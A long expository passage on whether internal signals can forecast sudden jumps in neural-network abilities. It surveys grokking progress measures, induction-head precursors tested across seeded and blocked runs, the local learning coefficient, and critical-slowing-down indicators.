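One explanation for a long plateau followed by a jump is that the network searches at random until it happens to find the solution. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested this on a problem that might seem solvable only by luck. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

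Many kinds of network solved the problem, nearly always after a long stretch without visible progress. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. If training were a random search, some runs would have succeeded almost at once, because the first guess would be as likely to be right as any later one. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

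Barak and colleagues also explained why a network can make internal progress long before its accuracy jumps. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. In a simple network, the gradients for relevant inputs differ in size from those for irrelevant ones from the start. Each step amplifies the relevant weights a little more, but the error barely changes until they dominate. For one idealised network with long inputs, they proved that nearly all the training time passes before the error falls below 49%, when guessing gives 50%.

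As a measure of this hidden progress, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The measure grew while accuracy stayed flat. The researchers also trained on noise, where there was nothing to learn, and the measure followed a visibly different path. The comparison matters because weights move in every training run, so movement alone would be poor evidence that an ability would emerge.

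### How a network adds by rotation

Barak and colleagues derived their measure from theory, whereas Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived theirs by reverse-engineering a trained network.

The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind used in language models, and its hidden states had 128 numbers each. Training included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity, the networks did not grok.

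Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It combines two positions using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sin(w(a + b)). Then it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). When c is the correct sum, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.

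With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, the correct answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network added the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore uses these frequencies, and most of the rest of its output is slightly harmful.

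### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of the circuit was present at each point. Write z for the network's output scores and z_key for the part of z that consists of waves in a + b at the five frequencies. Their two progress measures are then

restricted loss = loss of (z_key + a constant)

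excluded loss = loss of (z − z_key), on the training pairs

Restricted loss measures how well the network performs using only the circuit, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss measures how well the network performs on its training pairs with the circuit removed. It is low while the network relies mostly on memorised pairs, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead.

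| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, training loss and test loss are both flat, so nothing in the network's behaviour shows that it is replacing memorisation with the circuit. Weight decay seems to drive the replacement, because the circuit can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation requires.

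The jump in test accuracy comes after the circuit has formed, in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the network's memorised solution. Until then, that solution, which is useless on new pairs, adds noise to the circuit's answers. The internal change began about 8,000 epochs before accuracy jumped, more than half the length of the whole process.

### Why this was not a forecast

Nobody could have used those 8,000 epochs of warning, because both measures require knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the network after it had grokked. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen, because they have no general theory of what level a measure must reach before the jump.

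Some of the other quantities they tracked can be measured without knowing which frequencies the network uses. One is how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, but this rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already falling. Another is the sum of the squared weights, which fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. It might therefore help forecast grokking, provided that the weights don't also shrink in networks that never grok.

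*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures like restricted loss are cumbersome and proposes a simpler one, the average distance between the vectors that the network assigns to neighbouring numbers. It reports that this distance changes almost exactly as test loss does. That is appealing for explaining grokking, but a measure that moves together with test loss gives no earlier warning than test loss itself. The paper also reports that the choice of training pairs limits the accuracy a network can eventually reach. The internal change can therefore happen without the full ability following, in which case an alarm based on it would be false.

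### Does the structure cause the jump?

A structure that forms before the jump could still be a by-product of something else. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tested this on addition modulo 97 by adding a second training objective that pulled together the hidden states of examples within chosen groups. In some runs each group contained pairs of numbers with the same sum, in others pairs with the same difference, and in others random pairs, with the same group sizes.

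Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 runs generalised with groups based on sums, 14 of 15 with groups based on differences, and none of 20 with random groups. Differences are the wrong answer to an addition problem, but a network can compute them from the same waves in a and b that it uses for sums, whereas it can only memorise random groups. Grokking therefore depended on whether the second objective encouraged features that also help with addition.

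The effect on timing was mixed. The fastest run with groups based on sums grokked at epoch 2,000, compared with 5,500 for the same starting weights without the extra objective. But at two of the three strengths tested, the typical run was slower than its counterpart. The extra objective had also made the weights two to three times larger, measured by the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When Howe held the norm at a low fixed value, all ten runs grokked, at a median of 8.6 times the normal speed. The timing of grokking therefore depends on both how far the structure has formed and how large the weights are.

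Howe tracked the structure with two measures that don't require the finished network. One is the share of variation in the number vectors that falls in their eight strongest frequencies at that point in training. The other is how much more alike the hidden states for unseen pairs are when the pairs have the same sum. The researcher still has to know that the solution will involve waves and sums. In all 51 runs that generalised, at least one measure had crossed a low threshold beforehand, and no run completed the wave structure without generalising.

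### First attempts at a forecast

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the first 400 steps of training whether a network would generalise by step 10,000. They had noticed that the training loss of networks that grok tends to oscillate. To measure the oscillations, they filtered out the slow trend in the loss and computed the variance of what remained. Across a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the settings with strong early oscillations were broadly those with high final accuracy.

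The method aims to predict whether a network will grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Some of the runs they counted as failures may also have been stopped too soon. They estimated how long grokking takes under settings known to work, allowed 1,000 more steps, and counted a run as a failure if it had not generalised by then. The runs in the grid differed in learning rate or weight decay, both of which a developer already knows, so a table of settings that worked before might predict the outcome just as well. The signal also comes from the loss curve rather than from inside the network.

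A more recent approach measures the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) takes one training step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, repeats the two steps in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights. If the loss is locally flat, the order makes no difference. The method raises an alarm when the difference, scaled by the size of the steps, reaches ten times its early value and is at least 20. The alarm preceded grokking in all 11 runs that had both an alarm and grokking on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 runs that grokked on a nested-bracket tracking task.

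These counts leave out runs that never grokked, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. That is a serious gap because the alarm comes so early. At slow learning rates, 90% to 97% of the time to grokking still remained. Xu's formula for the lead time on SCAN, 0.149 × t^1.18 for a run that groks at step t, also fails for slow runs. Beyond about 39,000 steps it gives a lead time longer than the run itself, and one of the SCAN settings took about 115,000 steps.

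*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts when grokking will occur. It uses spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variation is spread over different directions, which falls towards a critical value as grokking approaches. A curve relating the gap between the entropy and this value to the time left before grokking explained 54% of the variation in that time. On runs left out of the fit, the prediction first came within 20% of the true time about 12,000 steps in advance on average. But someone watching a run would not know when the prediction had become that accurate, because checking it requires knowing when the jump happened. The curve was also fitted only to runs that grokked.

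### Scoring forecasts on 466 runs

Howe set out to score such forecasts properly, using 466 grokking runs that included many failures. Some runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and others trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, following *Omnigrok* (2022), which showed that grokking isn't confined to arithmetic. *Omnigrok* traces the delay in generalisation to weights that are too large. Above a certain weight norm, training loss can be low while test loss is still high, so a network memorises quickly but generalises only as its weights slowly shrink. Constraining the norm almost eliminated the delay.

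In ordinary runs, then, the weight norm indicates how close a network is to generalising. Howe's best forecaster on the digit task combined it with other internal signals, including a probe for task structure of the kind described above. On runs with new random seeds, it predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay between memorising the training examples and generalising. It gave no false alarms on networks that had settled into the wrong structure. Howe then registered predictions in advance and trained new networks, some with the norm held at a value that hadn't appeared in the earlier data. The median lead was 18,000 steps, against a pass mark of 5,200.

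This result is much stronger than one obtained by applying a measure retrospectively to a single finished network, because the forecaster was fixed before the new runs existed. The forecaster still depended on the new runs resembling the old ones in the relevant respects.

### What happens when the training recipe changes

To test this dependence, Howe fitted forecasters only on ordinary runs and applied them to runs with interventions, such as holding the weight norm fixed or adding an objective that encouraged certain structures. Across the whole collection, such interventions changed the timing of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. The norm-based forecaster's median lead fell to zero. The combined forecaster, which had controlled false alarms best on ordinary runs, also failed. The structure probe, used alone, kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps.

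The combined forecaster failed under the interventions because of the same features that had made it reliable in ordinary runs. In ordinary runs, a network with some of the right structure but very large weights isn't about to generalise. A forecaster trained on those runs can avoid false alarms by using the structure as a signal only after the weights have shrunk. The interventions held the weights at sizes where no ordinary run had generalised, but the networks still generalised, so the forecaster discounted structure that was a real warning.

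A developer could run into the same problem after changing the optimiser, the weight decay or the data. Tests on past runs would favour the forecaster with the fewest false alarms, which may be the one most closely tied to the old training setup. The structure probe avoids this problem because it measures structure that the solution needs under any training setup. But the probe gives false alarms when that structure forms in networks that never generalise.

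Howe's partial remedy was to raise an alarm only when the probe detected the structure and the weight norm was in a range where generalisation was possible. Howe took the limits of this range from the earlier experiments on what controls grokking rather than fitting them to the forecasting data. Under the same interventions, this rule gave a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no events. It worked because Howe already knew why the weight norm mattered, and learning that had taken many experiments on a very simple system.

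On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%, even with this kind of knowledge. Some networks in the collection had formed the complete structure but could not generalise for some other reason, and these showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before their jumps. Howe's other set of 95 arithmetic runs had no such cases. Anyone who scored the structure measures only on that set would have concluded that a completed structure never gives a false alarm.

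Thresholds also failed to transfer between arithmetic and handwritten digits, in either direction. A developer with a good threshold for one ability would therefore need new runs, including some that fail, before trusting a threshold for another.

Language models are even less like the models in grokking experiments. Barez and colleagues point out that their training differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to them. Howe's next step was to train small language models and start again with an ability whose precursor researchers already knew.

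## Induction heads: forecasting an ability from an earlier circuit

Howe chose to forecast the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, a language model with this ability raises the probability of "Dursley", even if the name never occurred in its training data. Transformers do this with a pair of attention heads that researchers call an induction circuit. One of the two heads tends to form first, and Howe used the scoring rules developed on the 466 grokking runs to test whether its appearance could warn of the ability.

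### Two heads that continue a pattern

At each position in a text, an attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier positions and copies information from the ones it attends to. Suppose a model has read "red fox runs red" and has to predict the next token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | runs | red |
| Record of the token before | none | red | fox | runs |

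A previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds a record of the token there to the current position's hidden state. In the sequence "red fox ... red", position 2 therefore holds "fox" together with a record that "red" came before it. At the second "red", an induction head in a later layer attends to position 2, because the record there matches the current token, and raises the score of "fox" as the next token. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens. It normally needs at least two layers, because the record has to exist before the induction head can use it.

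Researchers test for induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens, typically 50, followed by the same string again. The tokens are random so that memorised phrases can't help. At each token in the second copy, researchers measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score, and a perfect induction head scores 1. A previous-token score measures how much of a head's attention goes one position back.

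*What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads from a small language model lowered the score of one induction head from 0.70 to 0.01. The previous-token head is therefore part of the induction mechanism, which makes it a better candidate for an early warning than something that merely tends to appear earlier.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. For most of the first 2.5 billion training tokens, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms). By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times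 as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. After that, the difference hardly changed. Induction heads also formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the training loss showed a small bump in the same period.

The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Until then "Dursley" had followed "Mrs", and an induction head would predict the same word again.

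Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning appear together, but they may have a common cause, and Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each of the largest models. They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never formed induction heads, then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Experiments on formation matter because, as Barez and colleagues explain, removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, but doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability.

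In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is so abrupt. They trained two-layer transformers to label an image by finding a matching example earlier in the sequence. By holding chosen activations at fixed values during training, they could watch one part of the circuit develop while another was already in place. They identified three parts that each developed smoothly and whose interaction could explain the sudden drop in loss. Presumably, neither the previous-token head nor the induction head helps much with the task until both work. Performance on long tasks can jump in the same way when every step has to succeed, but with induction heads, researchers can measure the separate parts inside the network.

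The previous-token head does not have to come first, though. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied a simplified two-layer model with several weight matrices frozen. The model first learned which token to output, then which record to match, and last the previous-token step. A monitor that waited for the previous-token head in such a model might give very little warning. Howe measured the order in ordinary language models.

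### Predicting formation from the training settings

A developer can forecast induction heads reasonably well without looking inside the network at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size, meaning the number of sequences in each training step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The result is the step at which the best induction score starts to rise. Doubling the batch size makes the heads form in 23% fewer steps, although the model reads 55% more tokens by then. Model size made no detectable difference.

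The correlation between predicted and observed formation times, counted in tokens, was 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which seven they left out. Individual predictions can still be far off. For Pythia models, which use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives a formation time of about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens. An error of that size hardly affects the correlation because the number of tokens per training step ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models.

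The training data also determine whether the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. The heads also didn't form in models that read only 16 tokens at a time, probably because such short passages rarely repeat anything.

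Any internal signal has to improve on this formula, which takes almost no effort to apply. There is fairly little room for improvement, because formation times varied by only about 2% to 16% when Aoyama and colleagues repeated a configuration with three random seeds. But the formula can't predict any of that variation, because it gives the same prediction for every seed.

### Thirty runs that differ only in random seed

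Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned from an artificial language in which the current token determines the probabilities for the next one, except where a passage repeats. Howe varied the distance between a passage and its repeat so that a model couldn't copy from a set number of positions back instead of learning induction. Howe's first design had allowed this shortcut.

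Copy advantage measures how much repetition improves the model's predictions on random sequences. The event to be forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 7.4 times the probability. The alarm went off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

The 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier (range 825 to 1,125), or about 15% of the training up to that point. Models with earlier alarms almost always acquired the ability earlier too. The rank correlation between alarm and acquisition times was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 means the two orderings agree completely.

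Training loss ordered the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. Howe chose the threshold for the loss rule with hindsight, which favored the rule. It still gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and in the worst case it fired 25 steps after the event.

Partial copying did not help predict when the main jump would occur. The models' copy advantage rose slightly before the jump, which someone watching only behaviour might have taken as a warning, but its correlation with the date of the jump was −0.03. The previous-token head therefore provided information about timing that partial copying did not, at least for this one ability.

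To turn the alarm into a forecast of when the event would happen, Howe used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error and the other 15 to check it. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 checks. A forecast based only on the outcomes of earlier runs with these settings would have needed a range of up to 1,750 steps. The internal signal therefore narrowed the range by a factor of nearly six, although the slowest run took only 31% longer than the fastest.

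### Blocked runs and the first blind tests

Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability, and none of them set off the alarm. Ten were trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so copying would not have helped them predict the text. The other five had only one layer.

The previous-token head's score never rose above 0.061 in the ten runs without repetition, although Howe had expected the head to form there and cause false alarms. In this language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one unless a passage repeats. Looking one token back would therefore not have helped the models in these runs, which made the runs an easy test for the alarm.

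Before the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule that once the previous-token score reaches 0.10, the ability should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. The first test used ten new models with wider layers, trained on a language with less repetition. The forecast was right for all ten, and seven would have been enough to pass. The second test used ten more models with the original architecture, trained on a new language with different token-to-token probabilities. The forecast was right for nine, as expected of a 90% interval. The median warning time was about 1,000 steps in both tests, and none of the six accompanying blocked runs triggered a forecast.

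### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe next designed a "trap" language to trigger a false alarm. Its next-token probabilities depend on the current token and on a property of the token before it. Attending one token back therefore improves a model's predictions even when nothing repeats, so the previous-token head should form even in models that would not benefit from induction.

Howe trained ten blocked models on the trap language, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. A developer who had tested the alarm only on the simpler language would have seen no false alarms in ten blocked runs, then a false alarm in every run after a modest change in the data. Real text is more like the trap language in that the word before the current one nearly always helps to predict the next.

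The fix was to require two signs at the same evaluation: the previous-token head and the beginnings of copying in the model's output. Partial copying alone misfired in 2 of 10 runs. The combined signal gave no false alarms on the blocked runs in either language. It also put ten successful runs in the trap language in the correct order, with a median advance notice of 1,900 steps.

The repaired alarm is no longer purely internal, because one of its two signs is a behavioural measurement. It works because the two signs give false alarms for different reasons. Previous-token attention can develop for some other purpose, and a small copy advantage can appear briefly by chance, but a blocked model is unlikely to show both at once. Howe chose the combination before running the test, which was possible because the mechanism was already known.

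Across all of Howe's experiments, the appropriate alarm never went off in the 33 blocked runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 9% at the 95% confidence level. The 33 runs also include both easy cases, such as the one-layer models, and much harder ones in the trap language.

### From a fixed delay to a proportional rule

The fixed delay of about 975 steps held in the first two blind tests, but Howe then found settings that changed it. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

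What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. Across 80 runs, including both languages and every change of settings, the alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the training needed to acquire the ability. The middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the rule

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. If a model trains at a constant speed and the alarm goes off on day 50, the central forecast is day 59.5. The ability should arrive between day 55.5 (50 × 1.11) and day 68 (50 × 1.36), so the developer has between five and a half and 18 days' notice.

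Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In five new runs, with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, every model acquired the ability within the forecast range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time. The test was fairly lenient because the range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule forecasts steps 6,325 to 6,625. The proportional rule forecasts steps 6,105 to 7,480, a range of 1,375 steps, which is not much less than the whole spread of the original 30 runs. The proportional rule is most useful for new settings, where there are no earlier runs to consult.

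Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%. Howe suspects that different things the model could learn compete for the same weight updates, so that whatever delays induction stretches the whole process evenly. The rule also counts from the first step of training, so it is unclear where to start counting for an ability that a model learns late, for instance during a separate stage of training on long tasks.

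### What public checkpoints can and can't test

Howe also looked for the same order of events in models that other groups had trained on ordinary text. These were five versions of Pythia, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and two generations of OLMo, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In all seven, the previous-token head appeared before the ability. For each family, the table gives a checkpoint where the head had formed but the ability was still missing or weak.

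| Model | Tokens at checkpoint | Previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) | Ability present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

This is useful evidence that the order Bietti and colleagues found in their simplified model is not the usual one. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because OLMo-2's ability could have appeared anywhere between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens.

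The Pythia results give some reason to doubt the proportional rule. The precursor led the ability by one to eight checkpoints, depending on the version. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the ability appeared after step 512. Where the lead was two checkpoints or more, the alarm came at step 256 or earlier, so the ability took more than twice as many steps to appear as the alarm. Under the rule, it should take at most 1.36 times as many. Either the proportion differs in models trained on real text, or a threshold of 0.10 is too low for them.

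The larger problem is that the five Pythia versions share a batch size and a sequence length, and all acquire the ability between the same two checkpoints. A forecaster could correctly predict "by 2.1 billion tokens" for every version without measuring anything. With one run per configuration, we can't tell how much the precursor adds to a forecast based on the settings alone. That would take several runs that share the same settings but acquire the ability at different times, with checkpoints close enough together to show which run acquired it first.

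van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied the repeated runs. They released models with ten different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. But they kept Pythia's schedule of checkpoints, which jumps from step 512 to step 1,000, and induction heads appear in that gap. If all ten seeds acquire the ability between the same two checkpoints, they all get the same date. These collections also contain no blocked runs.

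Public checkpoints show that the timing of a warning depends heavily on the measure used. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted heads of each type in three models with about a billion active parameters. One OLMo model had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but did not have 30 moderately strong previous-token heads until 117 billion. A warning based on that previous-token count would have come long after the induction heads formed. Howe's measure uses only the strongest head, which makes more sense for a warning because one good previous-token head can be enough to supply the record of the previous token that induction heads use.

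The heads that perform induction also change during training. In Xu's three models, the heads that first passed the test for induction made up only part of the final circuit, and the two sets shared about a third of their combined members. In one model, the two strongest induction heads later lost the pattern almost completely. A monitor therefore has to rescore every head at each checkpoint. The ability can also fade. The best induction score in the smallest Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

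### How far copying is from planning

An induction head continues a repeated sequence with one search of the earlier text and one copy, whereas planning requires a model to represent moves or states that haven't happened yet and use them to choose what to do now. Howe also knew which head to watch, because researchers had worked out how induction heads work years before Howe trained the first model, but nobody has identified a precursor for most long-horizon capabilities.

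Induction heads can do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in the earlier sentence. Another helped sort lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Both heads also passed the standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues took this as a sign that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

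Later evidence has weakened that idea. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. The two studies disagree largely because Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured success on tasks. A warning sign that predicts when one kind of in-context learning will emerge may therefore be of little use for predicting the other.

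Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training, but they found no function-vector heads that became induction heads. They speculate that induction makes the more abstract function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads might be a precursor of learning from examples, just as previous-token heads are a precursor of induction. But nearly every language model with two or more layers forms induction heads, usually within the first few per cent of training, so we can't use their presence to predict whether a model will later learn to plan.

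## Warning signals that need no knowledge of the mechanism

Even without a known precursor such as the previous-token head, a developer could track some overall property of the network for signs that the network is reorganising, whatever it may be learning. Researchers have borrowed such properties from statistics, physics and the study of ecosystems close to collapse. So far these measures have been much better at detecting change than at forecasting it.

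### Counting the weights that matter

Some small changes to a trained network's weights raise the loss immediately, while others barely affect it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom there is to change the weights without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies to neural networks.

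Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be their volume. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, as ε shrinks

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Suppose there is one weight, w, and the loss is w². The settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if w has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. These contributions add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1, compared with 1.5 for three squared terms. The LLC is therefore a rough measure of how complex the network is. It doesn't measure steepness, since 100w² has the same LLC as w².

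Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, start from a checkpoint's weights w* and take a few hundred or a few thousand small training steps with random noise added. A weak pull towards w* keeps the weights nearby. The estimate is

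λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

where nβ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

For a language model with 3 million parameters, estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on one GPU. A version with fewer random walks took about two hours per training run on a TPU, another type of AI chip. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that holds, even the faster version would take nearly 5,000 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters.

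The estimates also need careful tuning. They diverge if the steps are too large, and if the pull towards w* is too weak, the weights move to a better solution. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. The estimates still look stable during training, and nobody has fully explained why. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats the estimates as valid for ranking points but warns that correct absolute values are hard to get. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), fixed sampling settings failed to transfer to another network, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which a true LLC cannot be. A developer therefore could not assume that an alarm threshold set on one model would work on the next.

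### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two models. They split each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage. In the language model, which had two attention layers, they found:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
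| 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| After 17,000 | No significant change identified |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, a good result for a measure that uses no knowledge of induction heads. The direction of the curve was less helpful, because the local learning coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming. An alarm set to detect rising complexity would have missed that stage. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up, still lists the last stage without an identified cause.

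The second model had about 50,000 parameters. It read pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and had to predict the next output. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell markedly over the same period, reflecting a change that ordinary monitoring could easily miss because the average loss alone would have suggested steady improvement. The loss curve did clearly show two of the four stage boundaries, while simpler measures of curvature showed only one.

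### Boundaries found after the run

Hoogland and colleagues found these stages in retrospect. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates from the whole run and looked for where its slope was zero, so the boundary at step 6,500 depends partly on estimates from later steps. A developer at step 6,500 would have seen the curve flatten without knowing whether it would stay flat. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and how small a slope counts as zero.

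Of the boundaries at steps 900, 6,500 and 17,000, only the one at 6,500 came just before induction heads, which began to form 2,000 steps later, so it looks like a warning only with hindsight. Hoogland and colleagues found a more specific early sign in the second stage, when the heads that would later form the induction circuit started to read from and write to a shared part of the hidden state, before the model's attention patterns or outputs changed measurably. To find this sign, they had to know which heads would form the circuit.

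*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces versions of the local learning coefficient (LLC) that apply to one part of a network or one kind of data, which helps to locate a change. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that the LLC could predict a transition before it happened.

### Lakes, climates and training runs

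Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem, because a lake or a climate system can look stable until it tips into a different state. Their best-known warning sign is critical slowing down. As *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) describes it, a system close to a transition recovers more slowly from disturbances, its variance rises, and successive measurements become more alike. A simple model shows why these go together. Let x be the system's distance from its resting state, and suppose that a share a of any disturbance remains after one time step:

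x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

The correlation between successive values is *a*, and the variance is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*². When *a* is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step and the variance is 1.3 times that of the noise. When *a* is 0.99, it takes 69 steps to halve and the variance is 50 times that of the noise. An observer can measure the rise without knowing what is pushing the system towards the transition, which is why the idea appeals to people who study emergent abilities.

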